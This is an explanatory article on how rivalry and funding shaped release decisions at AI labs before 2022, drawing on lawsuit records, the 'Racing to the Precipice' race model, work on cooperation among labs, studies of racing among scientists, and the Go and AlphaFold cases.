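# Competitive pressure and release decisions at AI labs before large language models became commercial

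## What were AI labs before 2022, and what did they release?

AI labs are organisations whose researchers build and study systems that learn from data. Between about 2010 and the end of 2021, a small number of them, several inside large technology companies, developed the methods behind today's chatbots. Most sold little or nothing. The labs released their results as papers, code and demonstrations, and late in the period as paid access to models. They still competed for scientific credit, researchers and money for large computers. It is hard to tell from the public record whether this competition hurried them or the lack of customers gave them room to be careful. Much of that record came out only between 2024 and 2026, through lawsuits.

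### The labs and who paid for them

| Lab | Founded | Who paid, up to the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | 1991 | Microsoft |
| DeepMind (London) | 2010 | Private investors, then Google from 2014 |
| Google Brain | 2011 | Google |
| Facebook AI Research | 2013 | Facebook |
| Allen Institute for AI (Seattle) | 2014 | Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft |
| OpenAI (San Francisco) | 2015 | Donors; from 2019 also investors, chiefly Microsoft |
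| Hugging Face | 2016 | Venture capital |
| AI21 Labs (Tel Aviv) | 2017 | Venture capital |
| Cohere (Toronto) | 2019 | Venture capital |
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Volunteers, with donated computing |
| Anthropic (San Francisco) | 2021 | Private investors |

Parent companies funded the corporate labs with profits from other businesses, which were advertising at Google and Facebook and software at Microsoft. The smaller groups varied more. The Allen Institute was a nonprofit. Hugging Face distributed other people's models, and EleutherAI's volunteers built open equivalents of models that companies had kept private. Cohere and AI21 planned from early on to sell products. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which sold nothing before 2022.

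Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. This account comes from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's 2026 ruling in Musk's later lawsuit, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. Rivalry with Google was therefore part of the lab's founding purpose, years before it had a product. OpenAI initially relied on donations, and the judge put Musk's at about $38 million, including office rent until September 2020.

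Cloud-computing companies offered OpenAI discounted or donated computing. According to an internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, found by the technology news site GeekWire, Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. That same month, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft over three years. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to name it as a sponsor in return, so a supplier was already asking something of OpenAI before it had any customers.

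### What a large language model is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which its makers set by training it on examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict the next word. It writes passages by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again, and a model that does this well enough can answer questions, translate or write code. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without involving its maker. Training and running a model takes computing power, or compute. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights and its GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, and compute bills grew accordingly.

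### From paper to product

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided a lab's decision about a finished result into what to release, when, and to whom. They described a field with strong norms of openness, but observed that few researchers or labs always published systems that other people could run, often for practical or commercial reasons. A lab that withheld something was therefore not necessarily doing so out of caution.

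When a lab publishes a paper, outsiders learn the method and that it works, and the lab cannot take back either. Knowing that the method works is sometimes more valuable than the method itself, because a competitor that knows something is possible will spend money on it that would have looked reckless before. The competitor must still do the engineering, gather the data and pay for compute. If the lab also publishes its code, the competitor can skip much of the engineering, and the lab cannot recall the copies.

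A lab that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all its remaining control over the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it on other data and remove its built-in restraints, and the lab can no longer monitor, fix or withdraw it. Google released the paper, code and weights for BERT, a language model, in autumn 2018. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with smaller versions, while it watched for misuse. Staged release delays this loss of control, but the lab still can't undo it once the weights are out.

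Demonstrations give away less than other kinds of release. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, everyone watching learned that a machine could do it. Researchers could read about the method in *Nature*, but DeepMind kept the program. It could not take back the knowledge that such a win was possible, or any ambition or alarm this caused in other labs.

Paid access usually runs through an API, a service that lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the lab's computers. The lab can refuse a customer, filter requests, change the model or switch it off. However, it cannot take back text the model has already written, and it will struggle to stop a determined customer from training an imitation on that text. A consumer product makes the same capability available to people with no technical skill. In principle the lab can withdraw the product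 at any time, but by the time it wants to, it may have subscribers and revenue to lose, and the public may know what to look for from competitors.

Whether a lab can undo a release depends little on how many people it reaches. A lab can shut down a chatbot with 100 million users because it runs on machines the lab controls, but it cannot recall weights that a thousand researchers have downloaded. Selling access also gave labs a reason to prefer releases they could withdraw, because few customers will pay for a model they can download for free. As labs became commercial, they became less open but better able to withdraw what they had released.

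### When the selling began

OpenAI announced paid access to GPT-3 in June 2020. A year later, Microsoft's GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. The first mass consumer product was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. GeekWire reported that it had 100 million users within two months.

This history of the earlier period stops at the end of 2021 rather than at ChatGPT's launch, because at least one leading lab spent most of the year before the launch working towards a sales figure. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that the goal people in the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her it mattered for Microsoft's continued investment. In February 2022, according to the order on FindLaw, Altman sent Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI "as we become a more commercial effort".

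Corporate labs already had some commercial uses for their work before 2022. Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. AI21 opened a competing paid service in August 2021. Google had been using language models in its search engine since 2019. But corporate labs mostly lacked a language model that people paid for or used as a product in its own right.

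### What the evidence is worth

Internal emails and notes are the best evidence of why a lab acted as it did, but nearly all of those now public were disclosed by people trying to win lawsuits. GeekWire, whose reporter reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case, described the latest batch as a partial record, selected to support his claims. Some pages also have gaps. For example, the public copy of a 2017 email about the cost of a computing deal lacks the figures.

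The defendants chose their own exhibits, which OpenAI (2025) attached to a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. Gonzalez Rogers drew on both sets in her ruling. Her citations show that Musk's side supplied Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI's side supplied Musk's proposal, made during the same quarrel, that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Lawyers picked these lines because each is damaging to somebody, and neither line shows how typical it was of what these people wrote to one another that year.

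Testimony has a different defect, which is that the witnesses were speaking years after the events and some had since become competitors. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever and Murati have each started AI companies too. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that only Musk testified that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises in 2017 and 2018. This is an advocate's summary, and Savitt had just won. Testimony is much stronger where the witness relied on notes from the time, as Murati did for the revenue target.

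Journalists' books include accounts from people who never gave evidence in court. They rest largely on interviews, some of them anonymous, and readers can seldom check a remembered conversation against a document. The dates on papers, code repositories and product announcements avoid most of these problems, since nobody wrote them for a court. They show when a lab made its work public, but rarely when it finished the work or why it waited, and they leave out work the lab never released.

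The evidence is uneven because the lawsuits made public many files from OpenAI and Microsoft, some from Google, and almost none from Facebook, the Allen Institute or the smaller groups. Conclusions about motive are therefore more reliable for OpenAI than for anyone else.

### United States v. Google

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in internet search, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had done so. AI research was a side matter in the case, but the proceedings made public a June 2019 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Google's progress in AI as one reason to invest in OpenAI. The government argued that Google's scale had put it beyond its competitors' reach, and an email from a competitor who felt left behind fits that argument well. The email is good evidence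 of what Scott told his superiors when he wanted them to approve an investment, but weaker evidence of how Microsoft as a whole saw the matter.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued first in a California state court in February 2024 and then in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had built a for-profit business on money he gave to a charity, and that Microsoft had helped them. Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases. Early on, she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case ran. In that ruling, covered by Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that the emails were "highly suggestive" but that whether a charitable trust had ever existed was "a toss-up". Fortune (2026) reported that by the eve of the trial, Musk's allegations had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust (the misuse of gifts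 made for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject both claims unanimously, because Musk had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he had three years to bring the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, with cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022, counting back from the federal filing. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The defence pointed to the for-profit company that OpenAI had announced in 2019, and Microsoft's lawyers emphasised a 2020 post in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured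 by Microsoft".

Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission or whether Microsoft had helped it to do so. Neither claim depended on whether competition had made OpenAI less careful about its releases. Savitt insisted that the decision was substantive, and his colleague Sarah Eddy argued that the defence on timing largely overlapped with the defence on the merits. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality", which is closer to what the jury found. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, reported that the jury found Musk knew as early as 2021 of the conduct he complained of, which suggests that a well-placed outsider could see OpenAI's commercial turn by then.

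The jury was only advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She accepted the verdict the same day and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

Musk immediately said he would appeal. Because the second phase was still open, he needed the judge's permission to appeal early, and he asked for it on 19 May. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, as of August 2026 she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal, while his antitrust claims, OpenAI's counterclaims and a mediation continued. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he intended to appeal, although it described the case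 as closed. The appeal reported that summer in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* belongs to a separate suit by xAI over trade secrets. Another case, an antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI, is set for trial in a Texas court on 15 March 2027 and may reveal more internal documents.

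## Can rivalry make a lab less careful when it has nothing to sell?

OpenAI's founding rivalry with Google shows that a lab can care about losing even when no sales are at stake. It is less clear that this makes a lab careless. There are theories of how it could, and two economists have measured something similar, though among biologists competing for credit rather than AI researchers.

### The race model

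*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has no customers, and the teams care only about whether the AI works safely and who builds it.

Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the first AI affects the outcome, so the losers' precautions make no difference. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

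The payoffs are:

- 1 to a team whose own AI works
- 1 − e to a team when a rival's AI works
- 0 to everyone if the winner's AI causes a disaster

Here e stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

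A team that cuts its safety precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail if the team wins. The model assumes that teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might get there gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly because the others had.

The easiest case to work through has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. The other team can win only if it cuts its own safety below s − D. If it does, its AI works with a probability just under s − D, and this is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

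s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e, where D is its lead and e is enmity, meaning how much the teams mind losing. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the lead stays the same but enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. With that lead and enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

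To calculate an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. But if µ is close to zero, skimping decides the race, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model under three assumptions about what the teams know.

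If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it already had a one-in-n chance of winning and would now win with a riskier AI. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

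If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses D/e, as in the two-team case. The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
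| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, and so, surprisingly, does more knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to come first.

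### How well the model fits labs before 2022

The model fits the period in one important way, since enmity alone can make labs less careful even when they have nothing to sell. It may also fit what labs knew, because Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case in which nobody knows any lab's capability, including their own. Researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. If that is right, labs began the period in the model's safest condition. A public success such as AlphaGo's moved them out of it by showing everyone who was ahead.

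Other assumptions in the model fit real labs badly. The model has one finishing line, but labs published one result after another, and a lab that lost one race could win the next. Losing was also less damaging than the model implies. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of large molecules. They found that those who lost a race to publish got less attention than the winners but were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

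In the model, harm falls on everybody equally, with no separate penalty for a careless winner. But a Go program with a bug or a language model that wrote abuse would mostly have embarrassed its maker, and Google and Facebook had large businesses that such embarrassment could hurt. The model therefore probably overstates how careless these companies would be. It is more accurate for releases that could hurt strangers without hurting the lab.

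Only some precautions slow a lab down. Months of testing delay a paper, but keeping a model's weights private takes no time. A lab could race to publish, collect the credit and still refuse to give out the model. Before 2022, races to publish first therefore put more pressure on the checks that came before a paper than on the decision about what else to release with it.

The model shows that, in principle, rivalry alone can make careful people cut precautions, even when they have nothing to sell. Its percentages are not estimates for any real lab.

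### When labs could be expected to cooperate on care

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield examined how companies might avoid such a race. All three worked at OpenAI, which faced this problem itself. They took responsible development to mean testing a system, assessing its likely social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon it if the risks were too high.

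Companies in most industries have reason to be careful, because buyers avoid unsafe products, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, and Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that law and markets make them pay for failures. These incentives were weaker in AI, where buyers could not easily judge a system's safety, and they barely affected a lab without buyers. Such a lab was under no pressure from customers to hurry, but it also could not lose customers by being careless.

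The argument about cooperation uses a game with two companies. Each either keeps up an acceptable level of care or cuts it. A company receives a if both are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it cuts care while the other company does not, and d if both cut. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, then care is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues drew five conditions from this, each of which makes cooperation likelier:

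- **High trust:** each company is confident that the other will be careful (p is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (a is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone does not lose much (b is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting care while the other does not (c is low).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both cut (d is low).

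Some invented payoffs show how care can become worthwhile without either company becoming kinder. With a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, each company does better by being less careful, whatever the other does. If being first becomes less valuable and c falls to 2, care is worthwhile for a company that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. If the companies also come to fear a race more, so that d falls to 0.5, that threshold drops to one third.

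Cooperation is harder when competitors are close, because a company that is slightly behind can take the lead by cutting corners. Disagreement about the risks also makes cooperation harder, because a cautious company will expect a less worried one to go ahead anyway. Askell and colleagues mentioned OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The promise addressed trust and exposure, but it was easy to make when nobody thought artificial general intelligence was near, and it did not cover the release of ordinary models in the meantime.

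Labs with wealthy parent companies and no sales met one of the conditions, low exposure, quite well. If such a lab waited and others did not, it lost credit and perhaps some recruits, but no revenue. Trust is harder to judge. Companies could learn from each other's papers what a rival's system could do, but much less about how the rival had tested it.

The two papers disagree less about openness than they seem to, because they deal with different kinds of information. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to be transparent, mainly about their intentions and conduct, so that they would trust each other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of rivals' capability increases the danger. A lab that publishes its best scores and says nothing about its checks therefore gives rivals the more dangerous kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues accepted, though, that secrecy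 can get in the way of trust.

Askell and colleagues questioned their own assumptions. Being first may not be worth much in AI, because later companies can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may also have no end, in which case companies compete to stay ahead and the pressure is strongest when the gaps between them are small. A company may also neglect safety without ever deciding to, or keep its commitments without others being able to verify it. They described the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and did not predict a race.

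### What scientists do when somebody might publish first

Theory doesn't settle how large the effect is. The best measurements come from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), which uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, a scientist usually grows a crystal of it, exposes the crystal to X-rays and fits a model of the molecule to the resulting data. The archive scores each structure on how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of a scientist's work separately from the importance of the protein.

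They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein. To measure a project's potential, they predicted how many citations its paper would collect in three years, using only facts a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the protein's organism and gene and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained about 18% of the variation in actual citation rankings. This makes it a rough measure, but scientists' own guesses about which projects will win recognition are also rough.

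Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. Among ordinary university and company scientists, about 6% of the low-potential projects ended in a race, with two teams working on the same protein at once. The rate for high-potential projects was almost 4 percentage points higher. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, where a typical project took 1.8 years from X-ray data to deposit. The structures from high-potential projects were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is a large gap.

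Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to study, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed was then smaller and no longer statistically significant.

A better check came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only about 20% of their structures in journals, against more than 80% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to race. Both groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the ordinary labs did worse work on important ones. Hill and Stein attributed this wider gap on important proteins to competition, and estimated that it sped up high-potential projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by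 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate holds only if hidden difficulty affected both groups equally. If the genomics teams also raced a little, the true effect is larger.

The genomics teams had the least reason to race, but they released their results more than a year faster on average, mostly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. The evidence that the other labs were racing is that they sped up on important proteins, while the genomics teams slowed down slightly.

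Hill and Stein also ran a questionnaire experiment in which they asked some structural biologists to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that a rival was unlikely. Among the 309 who replied, those told to imagine a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The group with a likely rival scored only 3.4% lower on a combined measure of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. People may not like to admit to skipping checks, so the true difference could be bigger. In a wider survey, 8,237 researchers from several sciences gave broadly similar answers, but the survey did not cover computer science.

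Other teams later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This usually meant starting from a new crystal and cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. A hurried AI paper often costs less to fix, because another group can rerun the code with better settings. But releasing model weights in a hurry is worse than publishing a poor protein structure, because the lab cannot recall them.

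The study's results carry over to AI only under certain conditions. Researchers must agree on which problems are important, they must lose out by coming second, and the quality of their work must depend more on patience than on luck. Go and protein folding, each with a clear target and a public test, come close to meeting these conditions. An open-ended effort to train better language models fits them less well. Quality in the study also means accuracy, so there is no evidence in it on whether scientists in a race take less care to avoid harming other people.

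Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied the same framework to models on Hugging Face. They followed 66,935 models that other people had adapted within a year from popular base models released in 2024. A model released 100 days later than another had roughly 10% fewer "likes" from users, after adjustment for downloads. When twice as many competing models were released in the same week, a model had about 4% to 5% fewer likes. Later release was associated with fewer likes in 11 of the 12 monthly groups, and a larger number of competing releases was in 10.

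This is evidence that haste can win attention, which gives even developers who share their work freely a reason to be early. It is poor evidence that haste damages the work, because the study measures quality only by likes and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged, they had no tests of performance or safety. The site's counts are also running totals, so older models have had longer to collect them. And the models date from after ChatGPT, when far more people were paying attention to the field.

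### Go, January 2016

Facebook and DeepMind were both working on Go in 2015, and neither planned to sell a Go program. That November two Facebook researchers, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu, described a program that played like a good amateur. The Go programmer Kierulf (2015) wrote about their paper in *Go at Facebook* and added that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at a surprise. In December Tian told *Wired* that the companies had a "friendly rivalry".

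DeepMind announced in *Nature* on 27 January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten a professional player, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Brueck (2016), in *Google's AI Has Defeated a World-Class Chinese "Go" Player*, reported the win as something people had thought impossible for computers. Hours earlier, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had posted about his own company's Go program, writing, "We're getting close". Inverse put the post about twelve hours before DeepMind's announcement, on the Tuesday night, while the *Guardian* columnist HAL 90210 (2016), in *No Go*, put it ten hours before, on the Wednesday morning. The post linked to a new version of the November paper, which reported that Facebook's program had come third in a computer Go competition.

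Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* suggested, without naming a source, that Facebook may have heard what was coming and rushed out the new version, typos included. The timing makes coincidence hard to believe, and typos are to be expected in a paper finished in a hurry. If the report is right, rivalry made a large company less careful about something it was not selling, though the harm was limited to a few spelling mistakes in a paper whose first version was already public.

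DeepMind, by contrast, waited for *Nature* to publish its result, although it knew from Facebook's paper that a wealthy competitor was working on the same problem and it could have posted the result online sooner. In the race model, a leader with a long lead behaves this way, and DeepMind's lead was long, since Facebook's program could not beat professionals. But DeepMind may not have waited out of caution, because a paper in *Nature* brought the magazine's cover as well as peer review.

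### Protein structures, 2021

In the protein case, a rival may have made a release more useful. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In late 2020 it did so well in an international contest that the organisers declared the problem essentially solved, according to Fortune (2021). Other scientists could not run it, so David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built its own program, RoseTTAFold, rather than wait. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, but other people could use it. The laboratory's parent, the Institute for Protein Design (2021), reported that scientists had submitted more than 4,500 proteins to its website in a month.

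The order of events in 2021 was:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | DeepMind submits its full paper to *Nature* |
| 15 June | Baker's laboratory posts its paper online |
| 18 June | Hassabis says that a paper, open code and free access are on the way |
| 15 July | *Nature* and *Science* publish the two papers, and DeepMind releases its code |
| 22 July | DeepMind and a European laboratory release 350,000 predicted structures |

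DeepMind was already planning to publish when the rival paper from Baker's laboratory appeared, so that paper did not prompt the decision. *Wired*'s *Without Code for DeepMind's Protein AI, One Lab Wrote Its Own* (2021) reported that DeepMind had sent its manuscript to *Nature* five weeks earlier, and that Baker's team did not know.

The rival could still have affected what came with the paper, or when outsiders heard about it. Hassabis ended DeepMind's silence three days after Baker's laboratory posted its work, which looks like a reply. He said his team had been "heads down working flat out", and promised code and broad free access. It is not publicly known whether DeepMind had already decided by May to release the code openly. DeepMind also made the program easier to run. The released version was about 16 times faster than the one used in the contest, according to lead researcher John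 Jumper, quoted in a report carried by Portside. That made it about as fast as RoseTTAFold. DeepMind may have been matching its rival, or simply doing what any team does before releasing software.

Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins* described the large release of structures a week later as covering every human protein. That release is harder to attribute to the rival, because a project of that scale with an outside partner takes planning, and Hassabis had mentioned free access in June.

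Nothing here suggests that either team was careless. DeepMind's paper went through peer review, and a faster program that scientists could inspect was more useful to them than a secret one. The race model doesn't cover this case, because in that model going faster always means taking less care. Pressure from a rival can make a lab more careful when the careful course is to publish the code so that others can check it, but the same pressure is harmful when the careful course is to keep a dangerous system private.

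### Signs of pressure and of room to wait

These cases suggest what to look for in a lab's decisions:

| Evidence | The lab was under pressure | The lab had room to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | The lab brings it forward after news of a rival | The lab keeps to its plan when a rival appears |
| Checks | The lab drops or shortens checks it had planned | The lab completes them, or adds more |
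| Important projects | They go faster than minor ones and contain more errors | They take as long as minor ones, or longer |
| Finished work | The lab releases it as soon as it runs | The lab holds it while staff test it or reviewers read it |
| Messages written before the decision | Staff name a rival and a deadline | Staff discuss quality, harm or the company's name |

A short gap between finishing work and releasing it is weak evidence by itself that a lab was racing. The structural-genomics teams had the shortest gaps even though they had the least reason to race. A short gap is stronger evidence if the lab usually takes longer, or if it hurried only where a rival was close.

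A long gap before publication shows that the lab didn't have to publish quickly, but not why it waited. It may have been keeping the result secret, planning to sell it or hoping for a better journal, and only messages from the time are likely to show which.

The most useful evidence is a plan dated before the rival acted. The AlphaFold 2 paper was submitted in May, which is enough to reject the idea that Baker's laboratory prompted it. No such document is public for Facebook's Go paper, so the evidence that Facebook hurried is a few hours' difference in timing and some typos.

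## What did companies want from their research labs?

Facebook and DeepMind both wanted credit for a Go program that neither planned to sell. Credit was worth money to the parent companies, mainly because it attracted researchers, who were scarce and could choose where to work. A lab without products could also give its parent prestige, software tools and improvements to existing services. The parent's goals affected how much time the lab had and who could hurry it.

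### What a parent company gained

The most obvious gain was improvement to existing services. Google's search engine handles billions of queries a day, so research that makes the results slightly better can pay for a lab that never sells anything. Free software tools were a less direct benefit. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in November 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch in early 2017. Students who learned these tools could start work at Google or Facebook already knowing the company's software, and outsiders found bugs and wrote extensions without pay.

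The prestige a lab brought its parent company is harder to value in money. In *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in *1843* magazine, Hodson put the audience for AlphaGo's match in Seoul at 280 million people. He thought such publicity was especially valuable to Google at a time when critics accused it of invading users' privacy and spreading fake news.

He also described owning a lab as defensive, because people who worked for DeepMind were not working for Facebook or Apple. This benefit didn't depend on the lab releasing anything, so by itself it put no pressure on anyone to finish quickly. But most researchers wanted to publish, and a company had to let them if it wanted to keep them.

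### Publishing to recruit

Researchers judge one another by their papers, which anyone can read. Future employers can see little of the work a researcher does inside a product. Joining a company that forbade publication therefore meant becoming less employable elsewhere and no longer discussing one's work with former colleagues.

Facebook hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to start Facebook AI Research, and he kept a part-time professorship at New York University. The lab's policy was to publish its results and often its code, so publishing the early Go paper was normal practice there. Facebook could keep this policy because competitors could not take its users by reading the papers.

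Apple kept its AI research secret and published almost nothing about it until December 2016. That month, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had recently become Apple's director of AI research, told a conference in Barcelona that its researchers could now publish and talk to academics. Apple's first paper, on making artificial training images more realistic, appeared the same month. The company remained as secretive as ever about its products, so it most likely made an exception for research because it needed to hire.

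Recruitment also gave labs a reason to produce results quickly. In February 2016, about three weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional, Musk told OpenAI's other leaders that they had to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months. It had to be enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice", he wrote, though it didn't need to be a major breakthrough. Sutskever replied that the team could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but one that changed the field would be harder, riskier and slower.

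The emails between Musk and Sutskever are unusually direct evidence that a lab with nothing to sell felt pressure to show results by a certain date. OpenAI (2024) published them, with some passages blacked out, to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. The remarks about recruiting had little to do with that argument, so it is less likely that OpenAI's lawyers chose the emails for those remarks. However, Sutskever offered Musk a modest result on time and declined to promise the larger one, which shows that the deadline alone did not determine what he promised.

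### What researchers cost

In October 2017 the *New York Times* reported that AI specialists, including some fresh from a doctorate, could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year or more in salary and company stock. The best-known specialists earned several times as much, even at a nonprofit. OpenAI's public tax return for 2016 shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, who joined partway through the year, more than $800,000. Both had come from Google. OpenAI spent roughly $11 million that year, more than $7 million of it on pay and benefits.

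DeepMind's UK wage bill, including pensions and travel, was £105 million in 2016, £200 million in 2017 and £400 million in 2018, according to eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London*. Part of the growth came from hiring more people. For 2019, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gave staff and related costs of £468 million and a workforce of about 1,000. That is about £468,000 per person, but the total includes more than pay, and a small number of very highly paid people raise the average. Many of DeepMind's researchers earned £1 million a year or more, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. Growth nearly stopped in 2020, when the figure was £473 million according to Analytics Drift, though other reports give different years for these totals.

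On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the lab was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening, defending how he and Sutskever had run it. He wrote that the lab was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). He added that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers or try to maximise the number that conferences accepted.

Brockman had reasons to put it this way, since he was writing to an unhappy donor and asking for enough money to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. If pay was the only reason people left, money would solve the problem and the management would not have to change. He also showed some interest in papers, predicting in the same paragraph that OpenAI would have more accepted papers per submitting author than any other lab in the field.

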